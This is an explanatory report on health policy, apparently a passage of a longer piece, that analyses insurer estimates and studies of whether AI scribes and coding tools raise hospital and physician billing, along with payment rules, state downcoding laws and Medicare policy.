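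### The September 2026 estimate

The association published a larger estimate on September 24, 2026, comparing hospital stays paid for by Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies in 2024 and 2025 with those in 2023. More complex coding added $942 million over the two years, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). About 70 percent of that, or $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses. These companies insure more than 100 million people, so the added cost is less than $5 per person per year.

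This time the main example was major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent among these patients, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told Niasse that treatment had not increased to match. She again gave the example of anemia, which hospitals diagnosed more often without giving more transfusions. The association said hospitals find such conditions by using scribes and software that scans existing records.

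The link to AI again depends on timing. The association says that complex coding grew while more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools. Hashmi asked reporters why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. She said there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely. In the association's release, Chalker says the mismatch suggests that AI is finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients". The evidence better supports his more careful statement to CNBC that several factors affect coding intensity and that AI tools seem to be "playing a role".

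The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context" needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. It again pointed to older and more complex patients, and said that AI helps hospitals record these patients' conditions properly and plan their care. Part of this is fair. The insurers didn't name any hospitals or products in their release, so outsiders can't check whether the hospitals with the largest increases were using AI, or when they started. A recorded diagnosis might also help a patient later, for example by leading her family doctor to repeat the blood test, and counting transfusions during the stay would not detect that benefit.

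Aging is a less convincing explanation, because older and sicker patients should need more treatment, and patients at two similar hospitals should age at about the same rate.

### How the totals fit together

News reports also attribute a figure of $2.3 billion to the association. It comes from the March work, and it is not an earlier version of the $942 million. The main figures cover different things:

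| Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | One anemia code in maternity stays at the hospitals studied | Between one and three years, depending on the source |
| $663 million | Hospital stays, nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient care, nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| $942 million | Hospital stays paid for by Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |
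| $653 million | The part of the $942 million from secondary diagnoses | Same |

The $2.3 billion is the sum of the $663 million and the $1.67 billion, according to the association's press release *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*. The period comes from a Healthcare Financial Management Association report (HFMA, 2026). Becker's describes both parts as national projections in *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*. The September estimate of $942 million has no outpatient part, so the closest comparison is with the $663 million. These two figures overlap in time and in the hospital stays they cover, so adding them would count some of the same spending twice.

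The outpatient figure is the largest and has the least evidence to support it. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed only hospital stays, and the association's press release includes no method for the $1.67 billion or check on whether outpatient treatment had changed.

Sources also differ on the period over which the $22 million arose. Wennberg and colleagues say "over the timeline of this analysis", the association's web report says one year, and Fortune (2026) says three. The method may explain the confusion. To estimate the cost of coding intensity in general, the analysts calculated what the 2024–2025 stays would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. If they used the same method for the anemia code, the $22 million is the extra cost of the last year alone, calculated with data from all three.

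This method removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts any real increase in illness as coding intensity. The insurers need the treatment test to rule that out, and in March they reported it for only one diagnosis. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coding without matching care caused about 20 percent of a 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or about 1.8 percentage points. That estimate includes whatever human coders would have added without AI.

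## The case that payment rules are the problem

Hospitals and insurers disagree about whether the longer note for the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes justifies the extra $40.42. A third view is that an extra paragraph shouldn't be worth $40.42. As long as insurers base the price of a visit on the text that describes it, any tool that writes fuller notes will raise spending, even if every word is true. On this view, the remedy is to change the prices and the rules.

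Companies that make billing software blame the billing system rather than AI, and say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. This view suits their interests, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which has no software to sell, reached a similar one. Its report *Administrative AI* (2026) warns that AI-assisted coding could push up costs "even if accurate", because the payment system rewards providers for documenting as much as possible. The report summarizes a private workshop of hospital, insurance, technology, investment and government leaders in January 2026, where one participant from a health plan said that "the cost will explode unless we bring prices down". It mostly records the participants' judgment and adds few new measurements.

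History partly supports this argument. Dai and colleagues note that electronic records have long prompted clinicians to add diagnoses that raise risk scores.

But the rules don't determine what a particular scribe writes. Two scribes working under the same rules could put the patient's diabetes in the plan or leave it in the history, and their makers have some control over which. Dai and colleagues write that the company Doximity now gives doctors a basic scribe for free, so other vendors compete on what their software does with the transcript, including how well it supports higher billing. Payment rules have led buyers to ask for this too, and vendors have chosen to meet that demand. Mac Boyter of the research firm KLAS told Trang about a hospital executive who called scribes "magic" in 2023 and now wants "coding uplift" from them.

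### How the arms race works

Dai and colleagues expect the gains from scribes to be temporary. Their "coding arms race" goes roughly like this:

1. Some health systems adopt scribes. Their notes support higher visit levels, and their revenue rises because prices have not changed yet.
2. Insurers see their spending go up. They audit more claims, downcode high-level visits automatically, or negotiate lower base rates when contracts come up for renewal.
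3. The lower rates also apply to practices that never had a scribe and never billed more.
4. Those practices now need a scribe to get back to their old income. By the time they buy one, insurers have already allowed for the extra billing.

*Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports a PwC survey in which nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends that would inflate costs the following year. Insurers could pay the higher bills and raise premiums, but Pearson, Polsky and Dai all told Trang that they see across-the-board rate cuts as inevitable. Polsky says that if the care hasn't changed, insurers have a duty to their members to pay less for it. Providers would then earn about as much as before, and would have "paid the vendors too much".

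### Ten practices and a fixed budget

An invented example shows why practices might keep buying scribes anyway. Suppose an insurer budgets $2.4 million a year for ten identical one-doctor practices. Each doctor bills for 2,000 visits a year, half at level 3 for $100 and half at level 4 for $140, for a total of $240,000. A scribe costs $4,000 a year and moves 200 visits from level 3 to level 4, which adds $8,000 to the doctor's bills. If the total for all ten practices exceeds the budget, the insurer cuts all its prices by the same percentage.

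| Practices with a scribe | Price cut | Income with a scribe, after paying for it | Income without a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | $240,000 |
| 3, before the insurer reacts | None | $244,000 | $240,000 |
| 3, after the insurer reacts | 1.0% | $241,545 | $237,624 |
| 9 | 2.9% | $236,777 | $233,010 |
| 10 | 3.2% | $236,000 | – |

Once all ten practices have scribes, the insurer spends the same as before and patients get the same care, but each practice is $4,000 poorer and that money, $40,000 in total, has gone to the vendors. Any practice that gave up its scribe would fall to $233,010, so none wants to go first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each practice does better by adopting a scribe whatever the others do, but all ten would earn more if none of them did.

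The example leaves out the relief of typing less, which may be worth $4,000 to a tired doctor. It also assumes a strict budget, which most insurers don't have. Medicare adjusts its conversion factor to keep spending level when it changes its own codes and policies. AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) puts that adjustment at 0.53 percent in the 2027 proposal. But doctors billing more 99214s under the existing rules don't trigger it. Private insurers can pass some of the cost on to employers and workers, so real practices would probably keep part of the gain, paid for through their patients' premiums.

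### What insurers have done

In October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. A spokesperson told Trang that the difference averages $50 a visit. Dai and colleagues report similar reviews at Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans.

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts told Trang that its costs per visit had risen 30 percent since 2021, and that AI tools were probably the reason. It is doubtful that they explain most of the rise, because the coding rules for office visits changed in 2021 and few doctors had an AI scribe until a couple of years later. PHTI cites an October 2025 STAT News article reporting that physicians were "furious" about the insurer's plan to go after doctors for overcharging.

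AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says these programs target a "small subset of outlier physicians" who are out of step with their peers, according to a *Daily News Clip* (2025) from the Connecticut Hospital Association. PHTI confirms that some plans compare a doctor's visit levels with those of colleagues who have similar patients. That comparison could flag early adopters of scribes. Once most of their colleagues have scribes too, the average goes up and the early adopters no longer stand out, but a doctor with unusually sick patients still does.

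Some of the policies have met opposition from medical societies and state regulators. Cigna paused its policy in California under pressure from medical societies, according to AAOS, the orthopedic surgeons' academy. The American Medical Association's *March 27, 2026* update on state advocacy reports that Maryland's insurance regulator penalized Cigna and ordered it to stop. PHTI says that several plans, which it does not name, have paused, delayed or rescinded policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny from states.

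Dai also worries that doctors may order unnecessary care to justify the bill if insurers accept a diagnosis only when they see treatment for it, as the Blue Cross analysis of anemia and transfusions might encourage them to do. A primary care doctor might refer a patient to a specialist unnecessarily, which leads to more tests and takes an appointment from someone who needs it.

### State laws against automatic downcoding

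Doctors' groups have been asking state legislatures for help, with some success. Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills on downcoding in 2026, and the legislatures of Indiana, Virginia and Illinois passed theirs, according to the American Medical Association's June 18, 2026 update. Arkansas passed a law in 2025 that gives insurers 30 days to tell a provider about a downcoded claim.

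Indiana's law took effect on July 1, 2026. HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026) says insurers there can't use only AI or another automated process to downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity, and that a person must first review the patient's medical record. According to ISMA, the state's medical association, the law also bans downcoding based only on diagnosis codes and requires insurers to explain reductions clearly.

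Illinois's original, stricter bill would have banned automated tools from downcoding altogether, required a doctor of the same or a similar specialty to make each decision, and taken effect immediately, according to Becker's *Illinois bill takes aim at AI-driven downcoding*. The version the governor signed on July 10 lets software flag claims as long as a person makes or reviews every decision, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. It also bars insurers from targeting clinicians who treat complex or chronically ill patients. Insurers have until January 1, 2028 to comply. State insurance laws generally can't reach employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so many privately insured Americans will see no change.

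The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* warns in its findings that improper downcoding could discourage doctors from treating complex patients. That concern is reasonable, because a doctor who manages several serious illnesses and writes short notes is at high risk of being downcoded by an algorithm that flags level 5 claims, even if no one in the practice has ever used a scribe.

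These laws protect doctors from crude algorithms, but by requiring a review of the record, they also make a full note even more valuable. A reviewer who reads the scribe's note for the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes finds two stable chronic illnesses and a prescription, and approves the 99214. She may not approve it for a doctor who did the same work but wrote a hurried note that recorded only half of it.

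They may also make downcoding a single office visit hardly worthwhile. PHTI puts an insurer's cost for each round of prior authorization, in which a doctor asks permission before providing a service, at $40 to $50. Checking a visit note probably costs less, but Cigna saves only $50 when its downcoding succeeds.

None of this limits the increase in billing itself. Dave Koehler, an Illinois senator, told the television station WAND that legislators had also talked about limiting upcoding, but that upcoding "is primarily illegal". Billing for a diagnosis the doctor never assessed is illegal, but that ban doesn't prevent a bill from rising because a scribe recorded something true.

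### What Medicare did in 2026

Oz predicted that AI would raise costs in the short term because, as Hughes reports, it would help "the current billing systems to work more effectively". In saying so, he came close to blaming the payment rules. Medicare's recent payment rules have mostly dealt with other issues.

In 2026 Medicare introduced an "efficiency adjustment", a 2.5 percent cut to the work RVUs of all codes that don't depend on time. Becker's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment* reports that the agency expects to make further cuts every three years, because services such as surgery tend to become quicker to perform. The same reasoning could apply to office visits if scribes save doctors time, but the proposed rule exempted evaluation and management visits as time-based services, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*.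 "Time-based" is a loose description, since doctors can choose the level of an office visit by medical decision-making instead of time. Medicare therefore cut payment for thousands of services but not for the visits whose billing levels scribes can raise.

The rule for 2027 includes a cut that does affect office visits. When a patient has a visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20 percent less for whichever costs less. CMS presents this as an end to duplicate billing, while AAFP warns that it could make comprehensive care harder to get. The cut doesn't change the payment gap between a 99213 and a 99214 for visits without a procedure.

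In November 2026, CMS also proposed anti-fraud rules that would make it easier to deny or revoke Medicare enrollment for providers suspected of fraud (Vaidya 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). The rules would not penalize doctors who bill from accurate notes, even though the third view expects accurate notes to raise spending.

### Disclosure and new prices

One of several proposals from PHTI's workshop is to make providers disclose when they use AI to generate or support their coding. This would help insurers, who had to guess in their own research which hospitals were using AI, though it wouldn't lower any bill. Disclosure would be most useful soon, while there are still practices without these tools for comparison. PHTI cites a survey of large health systems in which every one had adopted AI for documentation. Disclosures would also have to distinguish scribes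 from software that searches the record for codes, and give the date when each practice started using the tools.

Workshop participants generally supported lower prices. As a near-term step, PHTI suggests adjusting payment for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where coding intensity suddenly jumps. In the ten-practice example, the insurer could pay each practice that uses a scribe $133.33 for a level 4 visit instead of $140. That would take back the extra $8,000 and leave practices without scribes at $240,000, so it is much fairer than cutting every price.

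A rule based on jumps in billing levels, though, would let a practice that has billed too high for years keep its money, and it would give no credit to a practice that had been undercoding and corrected the mistake. A clinic that takes over a retiring colleague's sickest patients could look the same as one that bought a scribe. Any practice that knows the rule could also avoid it by raising its levels slowly.

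In the longer term, PHTI suggests revaluing the codes to reflect how AI changes the time and effort of a service. How far prices should fall would depend on how much work scribes save, and estimates vary widely. PHTI puts the saving at about two hours per physician per year, which would justify almost no cut. GAO's figure of two minutes per appointment would be up to a tenth of a 20-minute visit. Both savings are much smaller than the 42 percent price difference between a 99213 and a 99214, so a revaluation based only on time saved would leave most of the incentive in place. Narrowing that price difference would weaken the incentive more directly, but doctors with complex patients would lose income.

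Polsky's suggestion is simpler: if doctors need more pay, pay them more, and keep it separate from their use of AI.

### Who loses from a blanket cut

The main objection to cutting everyone's rates is that practices without scribes would lose money because of other practices' higher billing. Polsky thinks these will mostly be under-resourced practices. He told Trang that the tools are going to "the haves, not the have-nots", and gave the example of a practice without them, a single primary care doctor looking after a whole neighborhood.

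PHTI agrees that non-adopters tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, but its evidence is indirect. It relies on a federal data brief about hospitals' use of predictive AI in 2023 and 2024. Predictive AI is a different technology from scribes, and the brief has little information about doctors' offices. Dai and colleagues give better reasons to expect a gap. Small practices and safety-net clinics, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, may struggle to afford a subscription or worry about compliance risks. Large systems also have documentation specialists who can adjust the software and keep finding legitimate gains after rates have fallen.

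Free scribes weaken the argument about cost. A rural doctor can use Doximity's today, though she has to transfer each note into the patient's record herself because the product doesn't connect to it. If free tools spread quickly, fewer practices would face lower rates without a scribe, but the rate cuts would also come sooner.

DuPre, the Louisiana rheumatologist, doubts that any of this affects national costs much, because hospital care and tests cost far more than doctors' fees. Polsky replied that every part of health care has to deliver value, and that the system became so wasteful because people dismissed each part as too small. A 3 percent cut comes out of a small practice's own income, whatever its effect on the national total.

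### Paying per patient

Insurers could get rid of visit levels by paying a practice a fixed amount per patient. The doctor would then earn the same whether the note listed the patient's diabetes under the plan or the history, and a scribe would be worth its price only if it saved time or improved care.

But a flat amount would underpay the practice for sick patients, so insurers usually adjust it by risk score, and the diabetes entry then raises the payment again. Medicare already reduces payments to private plans to offset this kind of coding, and Dai and colleagues expect deeper reductions if AI finds more diagnoses. They also see a similar, probably smaller, risk in England's National Health Service, where recorded diagnoses affect some payments to primary care.

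Both incentives can apply at once. If a Medicare Advantage plan pays its doctors per visit, one sentence about stable diabetes in the visit note could raise both the doctor's fee and the plan's payment from Medicare.

Medicare's accountable care organizations are a partial compromise. Doctors in these groups still bill for each visit, but the group gets a share of the savings if its patients' total costs stay below a target, so higher visit levels count against it. CMS reports that 75 percent of the 476 groups earned a share in 2024, and that Medicare saved about $2.5 billion after paying them. CMS measures those savings against its own spending targets, and it raises a group's target, within limits, when its patients' recorded diagnoses make them look sicker.

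## How much of the rise in billing AI scribes caused

Billing levels for visits in the United States were rising for years before most doctors had an AI scribe. To measure how much scribes have added, researchers need to estimate what the same doctors would have billed without one. They have used very different methods, and their estimates of the extra revenue range from $167 to $2,629 a month per clinician. Some of that revenue comes from seeing more patients, which is extra care, and only the rest comes from billing more for each visit.

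### Randomized trials

Random assignment would give the clearest answer, because doctors with and without a scribe would otherwise differ only by chance. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a rival scribe called Nabla or to no scribe, for two months from November 2024. The researchers measured how long the physicians spent writing notes, and surveyed them about burnout, workload and the scribes' accuracy. They do not list visit levels or revenue among the outcomes. The Wisconsin trial did compare notes with bills, but only for diagnoses.

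The UCLA trial could still help measure the effect without a new experiment. Its 238 physicians presumably billed for their visits as usual, so someone could compare visit levels across the three groups. A small effect might be hard to see, though, because physicians used DAX in only 33.5 percent of their visits and Nabla in 29.5 percent. If a scribe added $3 to every visit it recorded, the average across all visits would rise by only about $1.

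### How difference-in-differences works

Without random assignment, the best studies so far use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much doctors' billing changed after they got a scribe, then subtract the change over the same period among doctors without one. The subtracted change estimates what would have happened anyway.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), a study of five academic medical centers, shows why it matters to subtract the change among clinicians without scribes. Clinicians who got a scribe averaged 28.2 visits a week before their center introduced the tools and 26.8 afterward, while those who didn't get one went from 26.3 to 24.5. Before rounding, the drops were 1.47 and 1.83, so weekly visits fell by 0.36 less among clinicians with scribes. Their drop alone would have suggested that scribes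 reduced visits. The full statistical model, which compares each clinician with their own earlier record and allows for changes from month to month, estimates a gain of 0.49 visits a week.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received a scribe. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the scribes were introduced.

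### The UCSF study

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to billing at UCSF Health, the University of California San Francisco's health system. The study covered 1,565 physicians and about 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. During that time, 698 of the physicians started using one of two commercial scribes. UCSF did not ask them to see more patients in return.

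| Outcome | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Insurers denied about the same share of claims from both groups. In the weeks before adoption, the two groups' figures moved roughly in parallel, as the method requires.

The weekly gain mixes extra visits with higher billing per visit. UCSF puts the increases at 5.8 percent for RVUs and 2.8 percent for visits, which is enough to separate them roughly:

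1. If 1.81 RVUs is 5.8 percent, the starting point was about 31.2 RVUs a week. If 0.80 visits is 2.8 percent, it was about 28.6 visits. That is 1.09 RVUs per visit.
2. Assume that the extra visits brought in as much as the usual ones. Then they account for 0.80 × 1.09, or 0.87 of the 1.81 RVUs.
3. The other 0.94 RVUs, slightly more than half, came from higher billing per visit.

The share is larger when calculated from the measured rise of 0.04 RVUs per visit. Over 29.4 visits a week, that rise comes to 1.18 RVUs, or about two-thirds of the gain. The two estimates differ partly because 0.04 is rounded, and partly because Holmgren and colleagues calculated it without the visits where several clinicians wrote the note or submitted charges.

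The split between extra visits and the rise per visit is uncertain because the number of extra visits is estimated so imprecisely. Within its confidence interval, extra visits could explain anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the weekly gain. The rise per visit is more certain, since its interval excludes zero, but it covers everything the physician billed for at the visit, including procedures. Holmgren told UCSF that it is still an open question whether physicians provided more services or coded the same ones differently.

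The dollar value of the 0.04 RVUs is unclear because the study may have counted only work RVUs, which cover the physician's work. Its average of 1.09 RVUs per visit is oddly low compared with the 2.85 total RVUs for a level 3 visit, and closer to the 1.30 work RVUs for that visit. Visits with no separate charge, such as checkups after surgery, would also pull the average down. If the study counted total RVUs, 0.04 is worth $1.34 at Medicare's 2026 rate. If it counted work RVUs, 0.04 is worth about $2.60, because moving from level 3 to level 4 adds only 0.62 work RVUs but $40.42 in payment. Holmgren and colleagues value the whole weekly gain at $3,044 a year, which would be about half the correct amount if they counted only work RVUs.

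### What could bias the UCSF estimate

Physicians at UCSF decided whether to sign up for the scribe and which visits to record. The model compares each doctor with their own past, so doctors who always bill at high levels don't distort the result. A doctor who signed up just as she was expanding her practice is a bigger problem, because her billing would have gone up anyway and her earlier trend wouldn't have shown the increase coming.

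Another bias probably runs the other way, making the scribes' effect look smaller than it is. The model adjusts for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score for serious illness based here on the year before the visit, so that a doctor whose patients really are getting sicker doesn't look like one who codes more aggressively. But a scribe can add to the diagnoses that feed the score. If a scribe's note puts a patient's kidney disease on record in March, her score is higher when she returns in June, and the model attributes part of a higher bill to her illness rather than to the scribe. The bias is probably small, since doctors had already recorded most serious illnesses before they had scribes.

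The model also adjusts for whether the doctor billed by time. If a fuller note lets a doctor bill a higher level by switching from time to medical decision-making, the adjustment could hide some of that increase too.

The steady denial rate is weaker evidence of accurate billing than some readers have taken it to be. In an editorial published with the study, Shreya Shah and Patricia Garcia of Stanford wrote that scribes can raise financial productivity "without compromising billing integrity", according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership. But insurers usually decide whether to pay for an office visit from the codes, without reading the note, so a 99214 for two stable illnesses looks the same on a claim whether or not the doctor gave the second one any thought. The data also end six months before Cigna began automatically reducing high-level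 claims.

### Five academic medical centers

Rotenstein and colleagues studied a larger sample of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom got a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. UCSF was one of the five centers in the study, so it is not fully independent of the UCSF study.

The researchers estimated revenue by multiplying each clinician's visits at every level by Medicare's 2025 prices. This leaves out procedures, so it comes closer than UCSF's RVUs to measuring the effect on visit levels. Clinicians with a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month (confidence interval $87 to $248).

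How much of the $167 comes from higher billing levels depends on whether the revenue model held the number of weekly visits constant. Rotenstein and colleagues write that all their models did, except the one that estimated visits. If this includes the revenue model, the whole $167 comes from billing more for the same number of visits, which is $1.40 a visit at about 119 visits a month.

The paper's discussion suggests another reading. It lists extra visits as one possible source of the money, alongside a shift toward levels 4 and 5, which they could be only if the model let the number of visits vary. In that case, half an extra visit a week, or about two a month, would bring in about $200 even at the level 3 price. That is more than $167, so it leaves no revenue to attribute to higher levels. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*,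 a press release from one of the centers, attributes the revenue entirely to seeing more patients. The paper doesn't settle which reading is right, so the extra payment per visit could be anywhere from nothing to about $1.40.

The effect on visits that clinicians record is probably larger than $167, which is an average over everyone with access to a scribe. Only 32 percent of them used it for at least half of their visits. The estimates are also most reliable for the first five months, when many clinicians were still getting used to the tool.

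### A staged rollout of Abridge

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, dealt better with the problem of volunteers. An academic health network with six hospitals gave its physicians access to Abridge in stages, without telling them in advance exactly when they would get it. They compared physicians who had access, whether or not they used the tool, with those still waiting. The usage data came from Abridge's platform, and the company gave administrative support.

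One academic study reports much larger effects than the others: five to six more visits a month per physician, three more visits at level 4 or 5, and about 35 more work RVUs. It describes the RVU increase as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is only about 15 percent of 226.8.

Even a 15 percent gain is hard to explain. Six extra visits would add 16.8 work RVUs if all were level 5, which is less than half the gain. The rest would have to come from something else, such as procedures or existing visits moving from level 4 to level 5. Physicians also kept the AI-written note in only 29 percent of sessions, which makes such a large effect on their total output more surprising.

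The three extra high-level visits don't show a change in coding either. If more than half of a physician's visits were already at level 4 or 5, five or six more visits of the usual kind would include about three at those levels. Aslim and colleagues estimate the number of high-level visits, not their share of all visits, yet they conclude that physicians' visits shifted toward higher levels.

They also conclude that the shift reflects care physicians delivered, not an increase in coding intensity. Like DuPre at FMOL, they suggest that fuller notes may be correcting earlier undercoding, but they don't test this by comparing notes or codes with what happened in the visits.

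### Before-and-after figures

Other studies compare clinicians only with their own past. The health system Providence (2026) studied 1,547 clinicians between July 2023 and March 2025, looking for a jump in each measure when they started using the scribe regularly. Healthcare Innovation reports an immediate increase of about seven RVUs. If that is per month, as the study's monthly data suggest, it is close to UCSF's 7.8. Appointments per day did not change.

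Providence's increase may not have come entirely from higher billing per visit, as it first appears. Clinicians could have kept the same number of appointments per day but worked more days a month, which would increase the RVUs they billed without raising the level of any visit. Without a comparison group, the researchers also can't separate the scribe's effect from that of other changes that happened at the same time.

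The change was bigger in primary care at a Massachusetts health system, according to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). Work RVUs were 1.5 percent higher 10 days after clinicians started using the scribe and 12.1 percent higher after 50 days. Only 66 of the 181 eligible clinicians volunteered. A person also reviewed and finalized every AI draft, so the human help may have contributed as much to the result as the software did.

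The most detailed billing figures come from McLeod Health, a system of seven hospitals in the Carolinas. Frost, Collier and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, followed 23 clinicians there through a 90-day pilot. The share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 60.9 to 64.7 percent, while the shares at levels 3 and 5 fell slightly. The number of visits by established patients rose by 8.5 percent. Together these changes were projected to bring in $2,629 per clinician per month, but higher levels accounted for only $379 of that, or $1.56 a visit, which is close to the figures in the academic studies.

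The other $2,250 needs more caution. McLeod's leaders had told clinicians to spend any time they saved on reducing after-hours work instead of seeing more patients, but visits still went up. The pilot began in October, and Frost and colleagues say they can't rule out a seasonal effect. They also excluded 16 clinicians who hadn't used the scribe enough, so their figures describe its heavier users. McLeod and the vendor did the financial analysis together as part of a standard evaluation, though one of the researchers checked the vendor's numbers against McLeod's own records.

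FMOL Health, a Suki customer, also reported a 6.5 percent rise in level 4 visits with the product. If about half of its visits were already at level 4 and the total number didn't change, the rise would be about three percentage points, close to McLeod's. Both Suki and the product McLeod chose help with coding, so neither result separates the effect of fuller notes from the effect of coding help. KLAS heard one hospital executive ask for "coding uplift", but that is even weaker evidence.

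*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a newer figure from the Peterson Health Technology Institute. One system in the institute's work gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month, about four times UCSF's $3,044 a year. But this total can't show how much of the gain came from extra patients, and the institute was looking at billing tools as well as scribes.

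### The 2021 rule change and Trilliant Health's six systems

Trilliant Health reported the most striking increases, but they are the hardest to attribute to scribes. It chose six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes, then tracked the share of office visits billed at level 4 or 5 from 2018 to 2024. The share rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. The system with the highest share billed 80 percent of new patients' visits at level 4 or 5 by 2024.

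Most of those years came before AI scribes were common. UCSF, for example, first offered one in August 2023 and began its broad rollout in March 2024. A tool that arrived in 2023 can't have caused an increase that began in 2019, and comparing 2018 with 2024 doesn't show when the increase happened.

The 2021 rules also took effect midway through the period. Until then, the billing level depended on the history and examination as well as medical decision-making, so a doctor who made a moderately complex decision after a brief examination might have had to bill level 3. From January 2021, the same visit could be billed at level 4 without a longer note or any new software.

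The rule change could also explain why levels rose more for new patients. Under the old rules, a new patient's visit had to meet the standard for all three elements, while an established patient's needed only two. Dropping the history and examination requirements therefore loosened the rules more for new patients.

Trilliant Health mentions the rule change and points out that the increases were similar across very different systems, which suggests an outside cause. That is a good argument against misconduct at one or two hospitals, but it doesn't favor scribes over the new rules, which applied to everyone on the same day.

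The better evidence that scribes contributed to the rise is that billing levels kept rising after 2021. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose in every broad category of diagnosis. But doctors may have taken several years to get used to the new rules, and patients who had put off care during the pandemic may have come back sicker.

Trilliant Health's earlier research offers a rough comparison group for testing all of these explanations. In physician offices nationally, the share of visits billed as 99214 rose 6.5 points, from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023, mostly before AI scribes were widespread. Unlike the figure for the six systems, the national figure leaves out level 5 and stops a year earlier. Still, it suggests that much of the rise in the six systems would have happened without scribes.

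### What the Minnesota study will test

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, who warned that scribes could raise spending, are now studying whether scribes do so. Their University of Minnesota team is using national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, according to McDill (2026). The study is due to finish in December 2026.

It will cover the number of visits, the share at higher levels, the diagnoses recorded at each visit and the services billed. It will also split any rise in spending between clinicians who see more patients and those who code more intensively, which the UCSF figures allow only roughly. It should include many more community practices than the academic studies do.

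The date when a health system adopted a scribe doesn't show which of its clinicians use it, though. If only a third do, the average effect will look about a third as large as the effect on those clinicians. Claims also don't contain the notes or the conversations behind them, so the study can show how much billing rose but not whether the higher levels were correct.

### The effect per visit

Until those results arrive, the best estimates of the extra payment from higher billing per visit come from UCSF and the five academic centers. McLeod's figure is in the table because it measures visit levels directly, but it has no comparison group.

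| Study | Comparison | Extra payment per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues | Physicians with and without a scribe, before and after | $1.34, or about $2.60 if the RVUs cover only work |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Clinicians with and without a scribe, before and after | $0 to $1.40, depending on the model |
| Frost and colleagues | 23 frequent users, before and after | $1.56 |

The two better-designed studies therefore support an increase of between zero and about $2.60 a visit, averaged over all the visits of a clinician who has a scribe. The increase could be as high as about $4.50 if the true effect at UCSF is at the upper limit of its confidence interval. UCSF's central estimates correspond to about 3 to 6 visits in every 100 moving from level 3 to level 4, if nothing else about the billing changes. The invented example of ten practices and a fixed budget assumed 10 in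 100, which is more than these studies support.

An effect of this size explains only a minority of the increase in Trilliant Health's six systems. If just under half of a system's doctors had a scribe, as at UCSF, and those doctors moved 3 to 6 of every 100 visits up to level 4, the system's share of high-level visits would rise by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The actual rise for established patients was 7 to 12 points. A smaller share of doctors probably had scribes for most of 2024, so the true contribution was likely smaller.

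## What fuller diagnosis lists do to risk scores and quality ratings

One added diagnosis can be worth far more than a higher visit level, because Medicare uses diagnoses to set what it pays a private plan for all of the following year.

### What one diagnosis is worth

For each member, Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score, as MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage program payment system* (2024) explains. MedPAC is the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress. The raw score has a demographic part and a diagnosis part:

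raw score = age and sex term + a coefficient for each HCC on record

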